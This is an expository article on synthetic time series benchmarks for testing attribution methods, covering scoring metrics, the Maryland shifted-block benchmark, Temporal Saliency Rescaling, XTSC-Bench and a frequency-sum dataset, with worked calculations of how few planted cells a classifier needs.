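# Synthetic time series benchmarks for testing attribution methods

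## Why known answers are needed, and how an attribution is scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. Time series classification sorts these sequences into classes, such as healthy and diseased heartbeats or working and faulty engines. A neural network trained for this task returns a class and a degree of confidence, but no reasons. Attribution methods try to supply the reasons by scoring how much each input value contributed to a given prediction. Nobody knows the right scores for real recordings, so it is hard to tell a good method from a bad one. Researchers therefore generate artificial series in which they place the class-separating pattern at a known position, train networks on them, and check whether the attribution methods find the pattern. The artificial data and the scoring rules together make up a synthetic benchmark.

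A real example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads, each producing its own curve. Each curve is a channel (several papers say "feature"), each sampled moment is a time step, and one channel at one time step is a cell. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect right bundle branch block, a condition in which the electrical impulse reaches the right side of the heart late. They used 6,877 recordings, 1,857 of them with the condition, and reduced each lead to one average beat lasting 0.9 seconds.

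They then applied four attribution methods to one network's prediction for a single heartbeat from one patient. Each method returned an attribution map, the full grid of scores, with the same shape as the input. The four maps differed markedly. Shapley Value Sampling concentrated its high scores in one compact stretch of the beat, while KernelSHAP scattered them with no clear region.

Such conflicts are common. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) shows two conflicting maps for the same series from FordB, a public set of engine recordings. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work.

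### What the recurring methods compute

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the derivative of the network's output for the predicted class with respect to one cell. It measures how fast the output would change if the cell's value changed slightly.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information (often all zeros). It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between input and baseline. DeepLIFT also uses a baseline. It runs the baseline and the input through the network, compares each neuron's activation in the two runs, and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the cells.

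The SHAP family estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the cells are the players. One starts from the baseline, puts the real values back one cell at a time, notes how much each cell raises the output, and averages over all possible orders. Ten cells already have 3.6 million orders, so the practical methods approximate:

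- Shapley Value Sampling draws some of the orders at random and averages over those.
- KernelSHAP runs the network on many inputs in which random subsets of cells hold baseline values, then fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores.
- GradientSHAP adds noise to the input, picks random points between it and a baseline, and averages the gradient at those points times the difference between input and baseline.
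- DeepLiftSHAP runs DeepLIFT against a whole set of baselines and averages the results.

Occlusion, the most direct attribution method, replaces a cell or a block of neighbouring cells with a baseline value and measures how far the model's output falls.

Most of these methods date from 2017 or earlier and are still the standard baselines. *TimeSliver* (2026), which proposes a new explainable classifier, tests it against Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, among others, on seven datasets, four of them synthetic.

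Attribution methods disagree partly because they calculate different things. Take a network whose output equals the value of a single cell up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the cell holds the value 2, the gradient is 0, because a small change does not affect the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 2 × ½ = 1, because the output rises along only half of the path. Both results are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is evidence against a method only when the methods being compared share the same baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. The same paper cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that users treat as interchangeable. Even if different calculations explain the disagreement, someone who has to show a doctor a single map of a heartbeat still needs grounds for choosing one.

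### How the networks read a series

Three types of network recur in the benchmarks, and they take in a series quite differently. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested all three in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*.

A recurrent network reads a series one time step at a time. At each step it takes in all channels and updates an internal state, and it predicts the class from the state after the last step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A bidirectional LSTM reads the series both forwards and backwards.

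A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides short learned filters along the series. Each filter responds to a local shape wherever it occurs, and deeper layers combine the responses over longer stretches. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a version for long series. Its deeper filters skip time steps, so a few layers cover a long window.

A transformer compares every time step with every other and weights them by the results, which is called attention. It has no built-in reading order, so the designer adds codes to the input that give each step's position.

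### Why a convincing map proves little

A cardiologist cannot reliably pick the correct map from four attribution maps of a heartbeat, because the network may reach the right diagnosis using features that no cardiologist would use. If it does, the map that looks right to the cardiologist is wrong. In the ECG example, Shapley Value Sampling marked a stretch that matches a feature cardiologists look for when they diagnose the condition. But it put nearly all the weight on a single lead, although doctors have criteria on other leads as well. Turbé and colleagues point out that expert evaluation assumes the network has learned to use the features an expert would use, which is one of the things an attribution map is supposed to reveal.

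In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how badly visual inspection can mislead. They worked with image classifiers, where attribution maps are usually called saliency maps. In their first test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

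Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave practically the same picture however much of the network was randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Plain gradients passed the test, and so did the coarse map (Grad-CAM) on its own. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed scores with the original scores dropped to zero almost at once. An edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

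A second test shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit's strokes.

Later work qualified the verdicts on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When the researchers built tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed. A map that does not depend on the network still cannot explain it, but passing the test is not enough, because a map can change with every weight and still put its scores in the wrong place. The 2021 correction itself came from data built so that the experimenters knew which object mattered.

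### Overwriting the input

Perturbation metrics score an attribution map using the network's output instead of human judgment. One overwrites the highest-scoring share of cells with a neutral value and measures how much the prediction degrades. If the map has identified the cells that matter, the output should fall faster than when one overwrites random cells. Turbé and colleagues based their two scores, AUCS and F1S, on this idea.

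The standard objection is that an overwritten input is unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of how much information was removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of clean images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

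Their remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a map for every training and test image, overwrites the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and records its accuracy on altered test images. A lower accuracy indicates a better map. To check the procedure, they generated data with 16 variables, of which exactly four were known to carry information, and tested the worst possible ranking. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless variables were gone. On the photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings, and only two variants that combine many noisy copies of a map did clearly better.

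Hooker and colleagues concede that ROAR's retrained network is different from the one the maps describe. Turbé and colleagues add that a network trained on damaged data need not use the same cells as the original, so ROAR may measure how redundant the dataset is.

The hole left by the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object lies on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the procedure deletes it, and the new network predicts the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the removal masks alone, with no pixel values. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that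 saw the full images. They also ranked eight attribution methods by deleting the most relevant pixels first and again by deleting the least relevant first, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01.

Their own procedure, ROAD, fills the holes with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which makes the holes hard to spot, and does not require retraining. This filling raised the correlation to about 0.6, but another bias remains. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a blur filter. The filter has no access to the network, so it cannot add information about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The likely reason is that blurred maps lead to deletions in compact patches, which lower accuracy more than scattered deletions even when both are chosen without any knowledge of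 the network. Deleting a random rectangle that covered half of each bird photograph cut accuracy to 28%, while deleting half of the pixels at random left it at 71%.

All of these experiments used images. Neighbouring time steps also tend to resemble each other, so compact deletions could plausibly be rewarded in time series too, although these papers do not test this.

Synthetic series ease the problem of inputs unlike the training data. Ismail and colleagues know the process that generated their background signal, so they overwrite cells with values from that process. Turbé and colleagues, who also work with real recordings, overwrite random blocks with noise during training, so such blocks are not new to the network at evaluation. Even so, when overwriting leaves accuracy unchanged, the map may mark the wrong cells, or it may mark the right ones while the rest of the series holds enough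 information to maintain accuracy.

### Scoring a map against a mask

With artificial data, one can also compare the attribution map directly with the known answer. The generator inserts a planted feature, the pattern that separates the classes, and keeps a ground-truth mask with a 1 for every cell that contains the pattern and a 0 for every other cell. A localization metric measures how well the attribution map overlaps the mask. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a Python package that builds each series as a background plus a planted feature, stores the mask automatically, and includes eight localization metrics.

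Several of these measures are based on precision and recall. A cell counts as marked if its score is above a chosen cut-off. Precision is the share of marked cells that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask's cells that are marked. Ismail and colleagues use weighted versions that add up scores instead of counting cells, because a few cells often hold most of the total score. When all cells are included and no score is negative, weighted precision is the fraction of the total score that falls inside the mask, which is called relevance mass accuracy in Baer's package.

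Precision and recall depend on the cut-off, so the usual solution is to compute both at every cut-off. This means adding one cell at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and plotting precision against recall. The area under this precision-recall curve, AUC-PR, equals 1 when every planted cell ranks above all the unplanted ones. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the rank of each planted cell.

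Random scores do not bring AUC-PR down to 0. A random pick lands inside the mask as often as the mask is large, so the expected precision of random scores equals the prevalence, the share of cells that the mask marks as 1. Raw AUC-PR therefore flatters every method on datasets with long patterns. The normalised form corrects for this:

normalised AUC-PR = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

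It gives 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a ranking at the level of prevalence, and a negative number for anything worse.

### A series of ten time steps

Consider a series with one channel and ten time steps, with the planted feature at steps 4, 5 and 6. The prevalence is 0.3. Two attribution methods produce these maps for the same prediction:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
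|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Map A is blurry. It peaks in the right place and spills over on both sides. Map B is crisp, but its highest score sits on step 9, far from the planted feature. Going down each ranking gives:

| Rank | Map A: step | Precision | Recall | Map B: step | Precision | Recall |
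|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | any other | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Map A ranks the planted steps 1st, 2nd and 5th, so its AUC-PR is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.87. Map B ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th, which gives (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.64. After normalisation, the scores are 0.81 and 0.48.

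Relevance mass accuracy reverses the order. Map A has 20 of its 32 points of relevance inside the mask (0.63), and map B has 21 of its 30 (0.70). AUC-PR depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their size, and a mistake at the very top of the ranking lowers it sharply. Relevance mass accuracy counts every point of relevance outside the mask equally. A claim that one method "localizes better" than another is therefore incomplete without the metric.

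The zero point of the normalised score is also inexact with only ten steps. AUC-PR averages 0.45 over all random orderings of this series, well above the prevalence of 0.3, so map B's lead over chance is smaller than it looks. With 3,000 cells, 200 of them in the mask, the gap is only about 0.002.

These calculations compare a map with the mask, which records what the generator did, but an attribution method is meant to describe the network. The trained network's reliance, meaning what it uses to reach its prediction, may differ from the mask. Suppose the network in the example uses only steps 4 and 5, which are enough to tell the classes apart. Then map A correctly ranks step 6 low, and its AUC-PR measured against those two steps would be 1 instead of 0.87. Localization metrics therefore depend on the assumption, stated by Baer, that the network probably relies on the planted feature if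 that feature is the only thing that separates the classes and the network classifies accurately.

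## Shifted blocks in noise: the 2020 Maryland benchmark

Ismail and colleagues, then at the University of Maryland, planted about the simplest feature possible, a block of cells whose average is higher in one class and lower in the other. They compared ten attribution methods on four networks, and later researchers have reused their data, scoring rules and proposed remedy. The data are also simple enough that one can test Baer's assumption by hand, by calculating how much of the block a network needs to classify accurately.

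### The generator

Each sample has 50 channels and 50 time steps, which makes 2,500 cells. The generator first fills every channel with its own independent background series. It has seven processes to choose from:

- Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- a sine wave plus that noise
- a sine wave with randomly varying amplitude and frequency, plus noise
- an autoregressive series, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise
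- a continuous-time version of the autoregressive series
- a series (NARMA) in which each value depends on the previous ten in a nonlinear way
- draws from a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are random curves with a set relation between values at different times

The benchmark then selects a block of cells and adds 1 to each if the sample is in the positive class, or subtracts 1 if it is in the negative class. A network can detect this shift without learning anything about temporal order, a weakness that a later benchmark was designed to fix.

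The block comes in ten layouts. A follow-up from the same group, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), gives the sizes:

| Layout | Time steps × channels | Share of cells | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30 × 30 | 36% | fixed, moving |
| Small middle | 15 × 15 | 9% | fixed, moving |
| Rare time | 6 × 40 | 9.6% | fixed, moving |
| Rare channel | 40 × 6 | 9.6% | fixed, moving |
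| Positional time | 20 × 20 | 16% | one |
| Positional channel | 20 × 20 | 16% | one |

The 2020 paper puts the rare blocks at under 5% of cells, which does not match these sizes. Combining seven backgrounds with ten layouts gives 70 datasets. The benchmark also includes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one image axis treated as time. One reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' submission to the NeurIPS conference complained that six of its seven datasets were really images with one axis relabelled, and asked for processes that unfold in time, which the published version includes.

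The network has to use a larger share of a smaller block, because fewer of its cells are redundant. In the moving versions, the block's position varies between samples, so most cells are informative in only some of them. The large middle block is a partial exception because it always covers the 100 cells at the centre of the grid. The rare layouts imitate anomalies in which either most channels jump together briefly or a few channels stay high for most of the series.

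In the positional layouts, the sign of the shift no longer identifies the class, so the network has to learn where the block is. In positional time, each class has its own time window and the channels vary from sample to sample. In positional channel, each class has its own group of channels and the timing varies. The mask is questionable here because, if the windows do not overlap, a network can use the first class's window alone and predict the second class whenever that window contains no block. It would then classify every second-class sample from cells that the mask marks as 0.

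### From a map to a score

The four networks were an LSTM, a TCN, a transformer and an LSTM with "input-cell attention", which receives a weighted mix of all inputs so far at each step instead of only the current one. The comparison included most of the methods described above, as well as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, and two relatives of occlusion. Ismail and colleagues report results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, because some networks never learned the task on some datasets, and a map of a network that is guessing can't be expected to locate the informative inputs.

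For each remaining network and method, the evaluation runs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map and sort the cells by score.
2. Mark cells from the top down until they hold a given percentage of the map's total score. The percentage goes from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.
3. Overwrite the marked cells with values from the background process and record the network's accuracy.
4. Compare the marked cells with the mask, and compute weighted precision and weighted recall.
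5. Plot these values over all the percentages and take the area under each curve.

The random baseline takes the scores of some method and shuffles them across the cells.

The marking is based on share of total score rather than number of cells, because scores fell exponentially with rank in almost every map, for both synthetic data and brain scans.

Overwriting with background values only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Each new value is plausible by itself, but the network was never trained on blocks with half their cells overwritten.

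Weighted recall can be high even when a method misses most of the informative cells, although Ismail and colleagues introduce it as a measure of whether the method found them all. The formula divides the score of the marked planted cells by the score of all planted cells, so a planted cell with a score of zero does not count as missed. A map that puts its entire score on one planted cell out of 900 gets a weighted recall of 1.

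### The network mattered more than the method

The choice of network had the largest effect on precision and recall, while the attribution methods were hard to tell apart. The 2020 paper shows this in box plots. The 2021 follow-up has numbers for six methods, averaged over the ten layouts. Each entry is the area under the weighted precision curve minus the same area for random scores, for networks with ordinary training:

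| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP | DeepLiftSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.110 | −0.083 | −0.097 | −0.088 | −0.098 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | 0.061 | −0.040 | 0.069 | −0.014 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.263 |

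Average results vary about three times as much between networks as between methods. The networks' averages over the methods range from −0.10 to 0.20, while the methods' averages over the networks range from 0.00 to 0.10. The choice of method still matters, since on the TCN the four methods that use a baseline beat random by more than twice as much as the gradient does.

Part of that advantage may come from the data. If a network just added up all 2,500 cells, its gradient map would have the same value in every cell. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would multiply that value by the input, which reproduces the sample, and the sample has larger values inside the block. The method would therefore beat random scores even though the network gives the block no special weight.

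The LSTM does worse than random with every method. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already explained why its gradients favour the end of the series. The network predicts from its state after the last step, so the gradient for an early cell is a product with one factor for every step in between. In an LSTM, each factor is roughly the product of two gate values and a slope, all at most 1. If each factor were 0.9, a cell 40 steps before the end would keep 1.5% of its gradient.

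Their experiments used an earlier version of the 2020 data, with 100 channels and 100 time steps. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate, so it may not have used the block, and its gradient map's failure to mark the block is weak evidence against the map. With the block between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of samples correctly and must have used the block, yet the overlap between its gradient map and the sample rounded to zero. Input-cell attention gives the output a direct path to every earlier input, which is why the LSTM modified this way does much better in the table.

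### Right moment, wrong channel

Ismail and colleagues also scored time steps and channels separately. They counted a time step as planted if any channel was shifted at that step, and a channel as planted if it was shifted at any step. The methods did clearly better on time steps. Once a map marked a time step, it tended to mark nearly all the channels at that step, whatever their values, so recall over channels was very high and precision very low. In her dissertation, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (2022), Ismail distinguishes two kinds of failure: maps of recurrent networks tend to mark the last steps, while maps of TCNs and transformers mark the right steps but the wrong channels.

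Two comparisons suggest that the way a network takes in channels affects the quality of its gradient maps. An image-style CNN, treating the whole sample as a picture, produced maps that picked out the block across both time and channels, while the TCN's maps smeared across channels. The researchers also gave the TCN handwritten digits arranged in different ways. A digit produced a readable map as one channel with 784 steps, but a much poorer one as two channels with 392 steps or 28 channels with 28 steps. They attribute the problem to the "conflation" of time and channels, but leave the mathematical mechanism open. One plausible mechanism is that a TCN's first filters combine all channels at each time step, whereas an image filter covers only a few neighbouring rows. The researchers warn against treating series as images in practice, because accuracy often suffers.

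The accuracy curves ranked the methods differently than agreement with the mask did. On the middle layout with a TCN, SmoothGrad's top cells lowered accuracy faster than those of the gradient or DeepLiftSHAP, but SmoothGrad had the lowest precision and recall of the three. DeepLiftSHAP had the slowest drop in accuracy and the best agreement with the mask. In most cases, the methods with the steepest accuracy drops had the lowest precision and recall.

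### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

If methods find the right time steps but not the right channels, one can ask the two questions one after the other. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) is a wrapper that does this around any existing attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map of the sample.
2. For each time step, set all channels at that step to zero, recompute the whole map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The sum is the time score.
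3. For each time step with a time score above a threshold, set the channels to zero one at a time, recompute the map each time, and add up the changes again. The sum is the channel score. Below the threshold, the channel score is 0.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final score of each cell.

With the plain gradient inside the wrapper and a TCN as the network, Ismail and colleagues report these results. The precision-recall area should be high, and the accuracy area, which measures how much accuracy survives the overwriting, should be low:

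| Method | Middle: precision-recall area | Middle: accuracy area | Moving: precision-recall area | Moving: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

TSR has the best score in every column. In both precision-recall columns, it beats the best ordinary method by about 0.05, a real but modest gain. Random scores, which the table omits, would reach about 0.36 on the middle layout, or somewhat less if the area leaves out the ends of the curve. The rescaled maps looked clearly sharper for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP.

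The wrapper takes a lot of computation. Without a threshold, it computes 50 maps per sample for the time steps and another 2,500 for the cells. If only five time steps pass the threshold, the total falls to 300. A reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper objected that it gives no guidance on choosing this threshold. A faster variant masks each time step once and each channel once, which takes only 100 maps.

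The faster variant favors rectangles because every score is one number for the time step multiplied by one number for the channel. Suppose the signal sits in channel 1 at step 10 and in channel 2 at step 40. Both channels and both steps get high scores, so four cells score high on the map instead of two. The benchmark cannot reveal this fault because all its planted blocks are rectangles. It is unclear how far the full algorithm shares the fault, because the paper gives two versions of its step 3. The formula in the main text blanks the whole channel, which would have the same effect, while the one in the conference supplement blanks only the single cell. TSR also produces sharper maps on handwritten digits, which are not rectangles, and this is some evidence that it does more than fit the shape of the blocks.

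### How few cells a network needs

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every informative cell. Their data allow an exact estimate of how few it needs.

Take the Gaussian background and a block in a fixed position. A planted cell holds 1 plus noise in the positive class and −1 plus noise in the negative class. If the classes are equally common, the best way to use n planted cells is to average them and answer "positive" when the average is above zero. Averaging leaves the shift at 1 or −1 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√n. The answer is wrong only when the noise carries the average across zero, a distance of √n standard deviations. Hence

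accuracy = Φ(√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Planted cells read | Accuracy | Share of the middle block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 1.0% |

A classifier can pass the 95% threshold by using only three of the 900 cells, and could still pass a much stricter one with only a few more. In the 2021 follow-up, every network scored 99% or 100% on every layout, on test sets of 100 samples. A classifier that uses nine cells would have an 87% chance of getting all 100 right.

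A classifier can also succeed without locating the block, by adding up all 2,500 cells. A small block shifts this sum by 225, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 50. That is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, so the classifier errs about three times in a million, whether or not the block moves. The moving and small versions are therefore hardly more difficult to classify than the others, at least on this background.

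On the small middle layout, the correct gradient map for the classifier that uses nine planted cells marks only those nine, so its precision is 100%. The correct map for the classifier that sums all the cells is flat, so its precision is 9%, the same as for random scores. One network may therefore get better precision than another on this benchmark because its maps are more accurate or because it relies on fewer cells outside the block. Either could explain the large effect of network type.

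Redundancy also helps to explain why the drop in accuracy can diverge from precision. Suppose the evaluation follows an ideal map and overwrites 800 of the 900 planted cells in the middle layout. The classifier that adds up all cells still has a shift of 100 against noise of 50, and is right 97.7% of the time. The nine-cell classifier is reduced to guessing once its nine cells are overwritten. How steeply accuracy falls therefore depends on how many cells the network relies on, as well as on the quality of the map.

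With some backgrounds, cells outside the block are also useful. In the autoregressive series, each value is 0.9 times its predecessor plus fresh noise. The values have a standard deviation of about 2.3, which makes a shift of 1 hard to see. But if a network subtracts 0.9 times the last cell before the block from the first cell inside it, the only noise left is the fresh noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. Doing this in three channels again gives 95.8% accuracy. Half of the cells that such a network uses lie outside the mask, so an attribution method that correctly reported them would lose precision.

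These are ideal classifiers, and the calculation does not show where real networks fall between the extremes. The 2021 follow-up offers some indirect evidence that training matters. Its "saliency guided" training masks inputs with small gradients and penalises the network if its output changes. On the rare-channel layout, the TCN reached 100% accuracy with and without this procedure. The gradient's precision area was 0.058 above random with ordinary training and 0.244 above random with saliency guided training. The data, network type, attribution method and accuracy were the same, so the difference in score came from the trained network. But the procedure acts directly on gradients, so it may have made the maps less noisy without changing much of what the network uses.

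### XTSC-Bench

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) turned the Maryland generator into *XTSC-Bench*, a software tool with ready-made datasets, trained networks and metrics. It has 60 univariate datasets and 60 multivariate ones with 50 channels, all 50 time steps long. The appendix lists six background processes and ten layouts, but the main text lists seven processes. For each dataset they trained a CNN and an LSTM, and kept the networks with more than 90% accuracy. With a shift of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, two shifted cells would be enough to reach that accuracy.

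They compared 11 explainers. Eight were the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion, each with and without TSR. LEFTIST fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the series. The remaining two, TSEvo and Native Guide, return an altered series that the network would classify differently, and Höllig and colleagues converted the alterations into scores. Four properties counted:

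- reliability, the agreement with the mask
- faithfulness, the correlation between the scores of a set of cells and the change in output when one overwrites them
- robustness, the stability of the map under small changes to the input
- complexity, the degree to which the map spreads its score over many cells

No explainer was best overall. LEFTIST was the least faithful, which fits with its reliance on a substitute model. TSR made the maps slightly more concentrated but did not consistently bring them closer to the mask. When Höllig and colleagues measured how many of the top-ranked cells lie in the mask, the methods did slightly better without TSR. On the share of total score inside the mask, TSR helped the gradient and hurt GradientSHAP on univariate data. These results support TSR much less than those from 2020, when it won every comparison in a published table that covered only one wrapped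 method and one type of network.

Network type also mattered less. The CNN and the LSTM gave similar results on most metrics, but the plain gradient methods agreed slightly better with the mask on the multivariate CNNs, an advantage that disappeared with TSR. The comparison is narrow because it covers only two networks and omits the TCN and the transformer from the 2020 study.

Reliability was lower on multivariate than on univariate data, and it fell as the blocks got smaller. Höllig and colleagues conclude that explainers get worse as the data become more complex. But random scores would show the same trend, because their expected agreement with the mask equals the share of cells the mask covers. If the blocks have the Maryland sizes, a middle block covers 60% of a univariate series (30 of 50 cells) and 36% of a multivariate one (900 of 2,500), while a small block covers 30% and 9%. The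 comparison has no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to the explainers and how much to the smaller share of cells covered.

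## Classes set by the sum of two frequencies: the data and its settings

A network can solve the Maryland benchmark without using the order of the values. In *InterpretTime*, the first version of their paper, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) objected that classes in real series usually differ in how values follow one another. They also objected that the benchmark assumes a network uses all the redundant information in the block.

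Their first replacement used five chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air circulation. Each system was a class and produced three curves per sample. In two of the three versions of the data, they replaced parts of the curves with white noise. Every remaining stretch carried information about the class, so a mask could exclude the noise but not single out a pattern. Turbé and colleagues' March 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* uses a different dataset, in which short signals at known positions determine the class.

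### The recipe

Each sample has six channels of 500 time steps. The steps are 2 milliseconds apart, so a sample lasts one second. The generator builds it in four stages:

1. It fills every channel with a slow sine wave that has an amplitude of 0.5 and a random frequency between 2 and 5 Hz (cycles per second).
2. It picks two channels at random and adds a faster sine wave to each, lasting 100 steps and starting at a random position. These two bursts are the planted features. Their frequencies, f₁ and f₂, are random whole numbers from 10 to 50 Hz.
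3. In each of the other four channels, it adds a square wave with probability 0.5, also at a frequency between 10 and 50 Hz. The square waves are distractors.
4. It assigns the sample to class 1 if f₁ + f₂ is at least 60, and to class 0 otherwise.

A sample with bursts at 20 and 35 Hz belongs to class 0, and one with bursts at 28 and 35 Hz belongs to class 1. The 35 Hz burst appears in both, so it does not determine the class by itself.

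Turbé and colleagues say they modeled their dataset on BlockMNIST, an image dataset that Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built in 2021 to test gradient maps. Each image contains, in random order, a handwritten digit that determines the class and a second block that carries no information. In the time series version, the bursts correspond to the digit and the square waves to the uninformative block.

Frequency is hard to determine without using the order of the values. Over any whole number of cycles, a sine wave averages 0 and has the same spread of values, whatever its frequency. Shuffling the time steps inside a burst would destroy the frequency.

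The mask covers the two bursts, which occupy 200 of the 3,000 cells, so the prevalence is 6.7%. The classes are almost balanced. Each burst has 41 possible frequencies, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs. Of these, 861 (51.2%) add up to at least 60 and 820 (48.8%) add up to less.

### The most that one burst can give

Suppose a classifier uses only one burst, with frequency f. The sample belongs to class 1 if the other burst has a frequency of at least 60 − f, and f − 9 of the 41 possible values meet this condition. At 20 Hz, 11 values meet it, so the best guess is class 0, which is right 30 times out of 41. At 40 Hz, 31 values meet it, so the best guess is class 1. The best rule is to predict class 1 when f is at least 30 Hz, and class 0 otherwise. This rule is correct for 1,261 of the 1,681 frequency pairs, or 75.0%.

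The three networks that Turbé and colleagues trained reached 92.9% to 95.8% accuracy on test samples. According to the recipe, the generator draws everything else (the slow waves, the positions, the channels and the square waves) independently of f₁ and f₂, so only the bursts carry information about the class. Unless the code departs from the recipe and leaves a shortcut, these networks must use both bursts. Accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of reliance here than on the Maryland data, where a network can pass the threshold using three cells out of 900.

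A network can reach high accuracy without using both bursts in every sample. If one burst is at 50 Hz, the sample belongs to class 1 whatever the other burst is. If one is at 10 Hz, the sample belongs to class 0 in 40 cases out of 41. Consider a classifier that uses only the earlier burst when its frequency is 10–18 Hz or 42–50 Hz, and otherwise adds the two frequencies correctly. It misclassifies 81 of the 1,681 pairs, for an accuracy of 95.2%, yet it does not use the second burst in 44% of samples. A correct attribution map for those samples would leave half of the mask empty.

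Each burst also contains redundant information. Without noise, any five consecutive values of a sum of two sine waves satisfy a fixed relation with two unknown coefficients, which depend on the two frequencies. Six consecutive values give two such equations, usually enough to solve for both coefficients and hence for the frequency of the burst. In principle, 12 of the 200 planted cells could therefore determine the class. A network is unlikely to learn such a delicate calculation, and Turbé and colleagues also overwrite up to 80% of each series with noise during training, which should discourage reliance on a few particular cells. However, a network may still use only part of each burst, so their objection to the Maryland benchmark also applies to their own data if one scores maps against the full mask.

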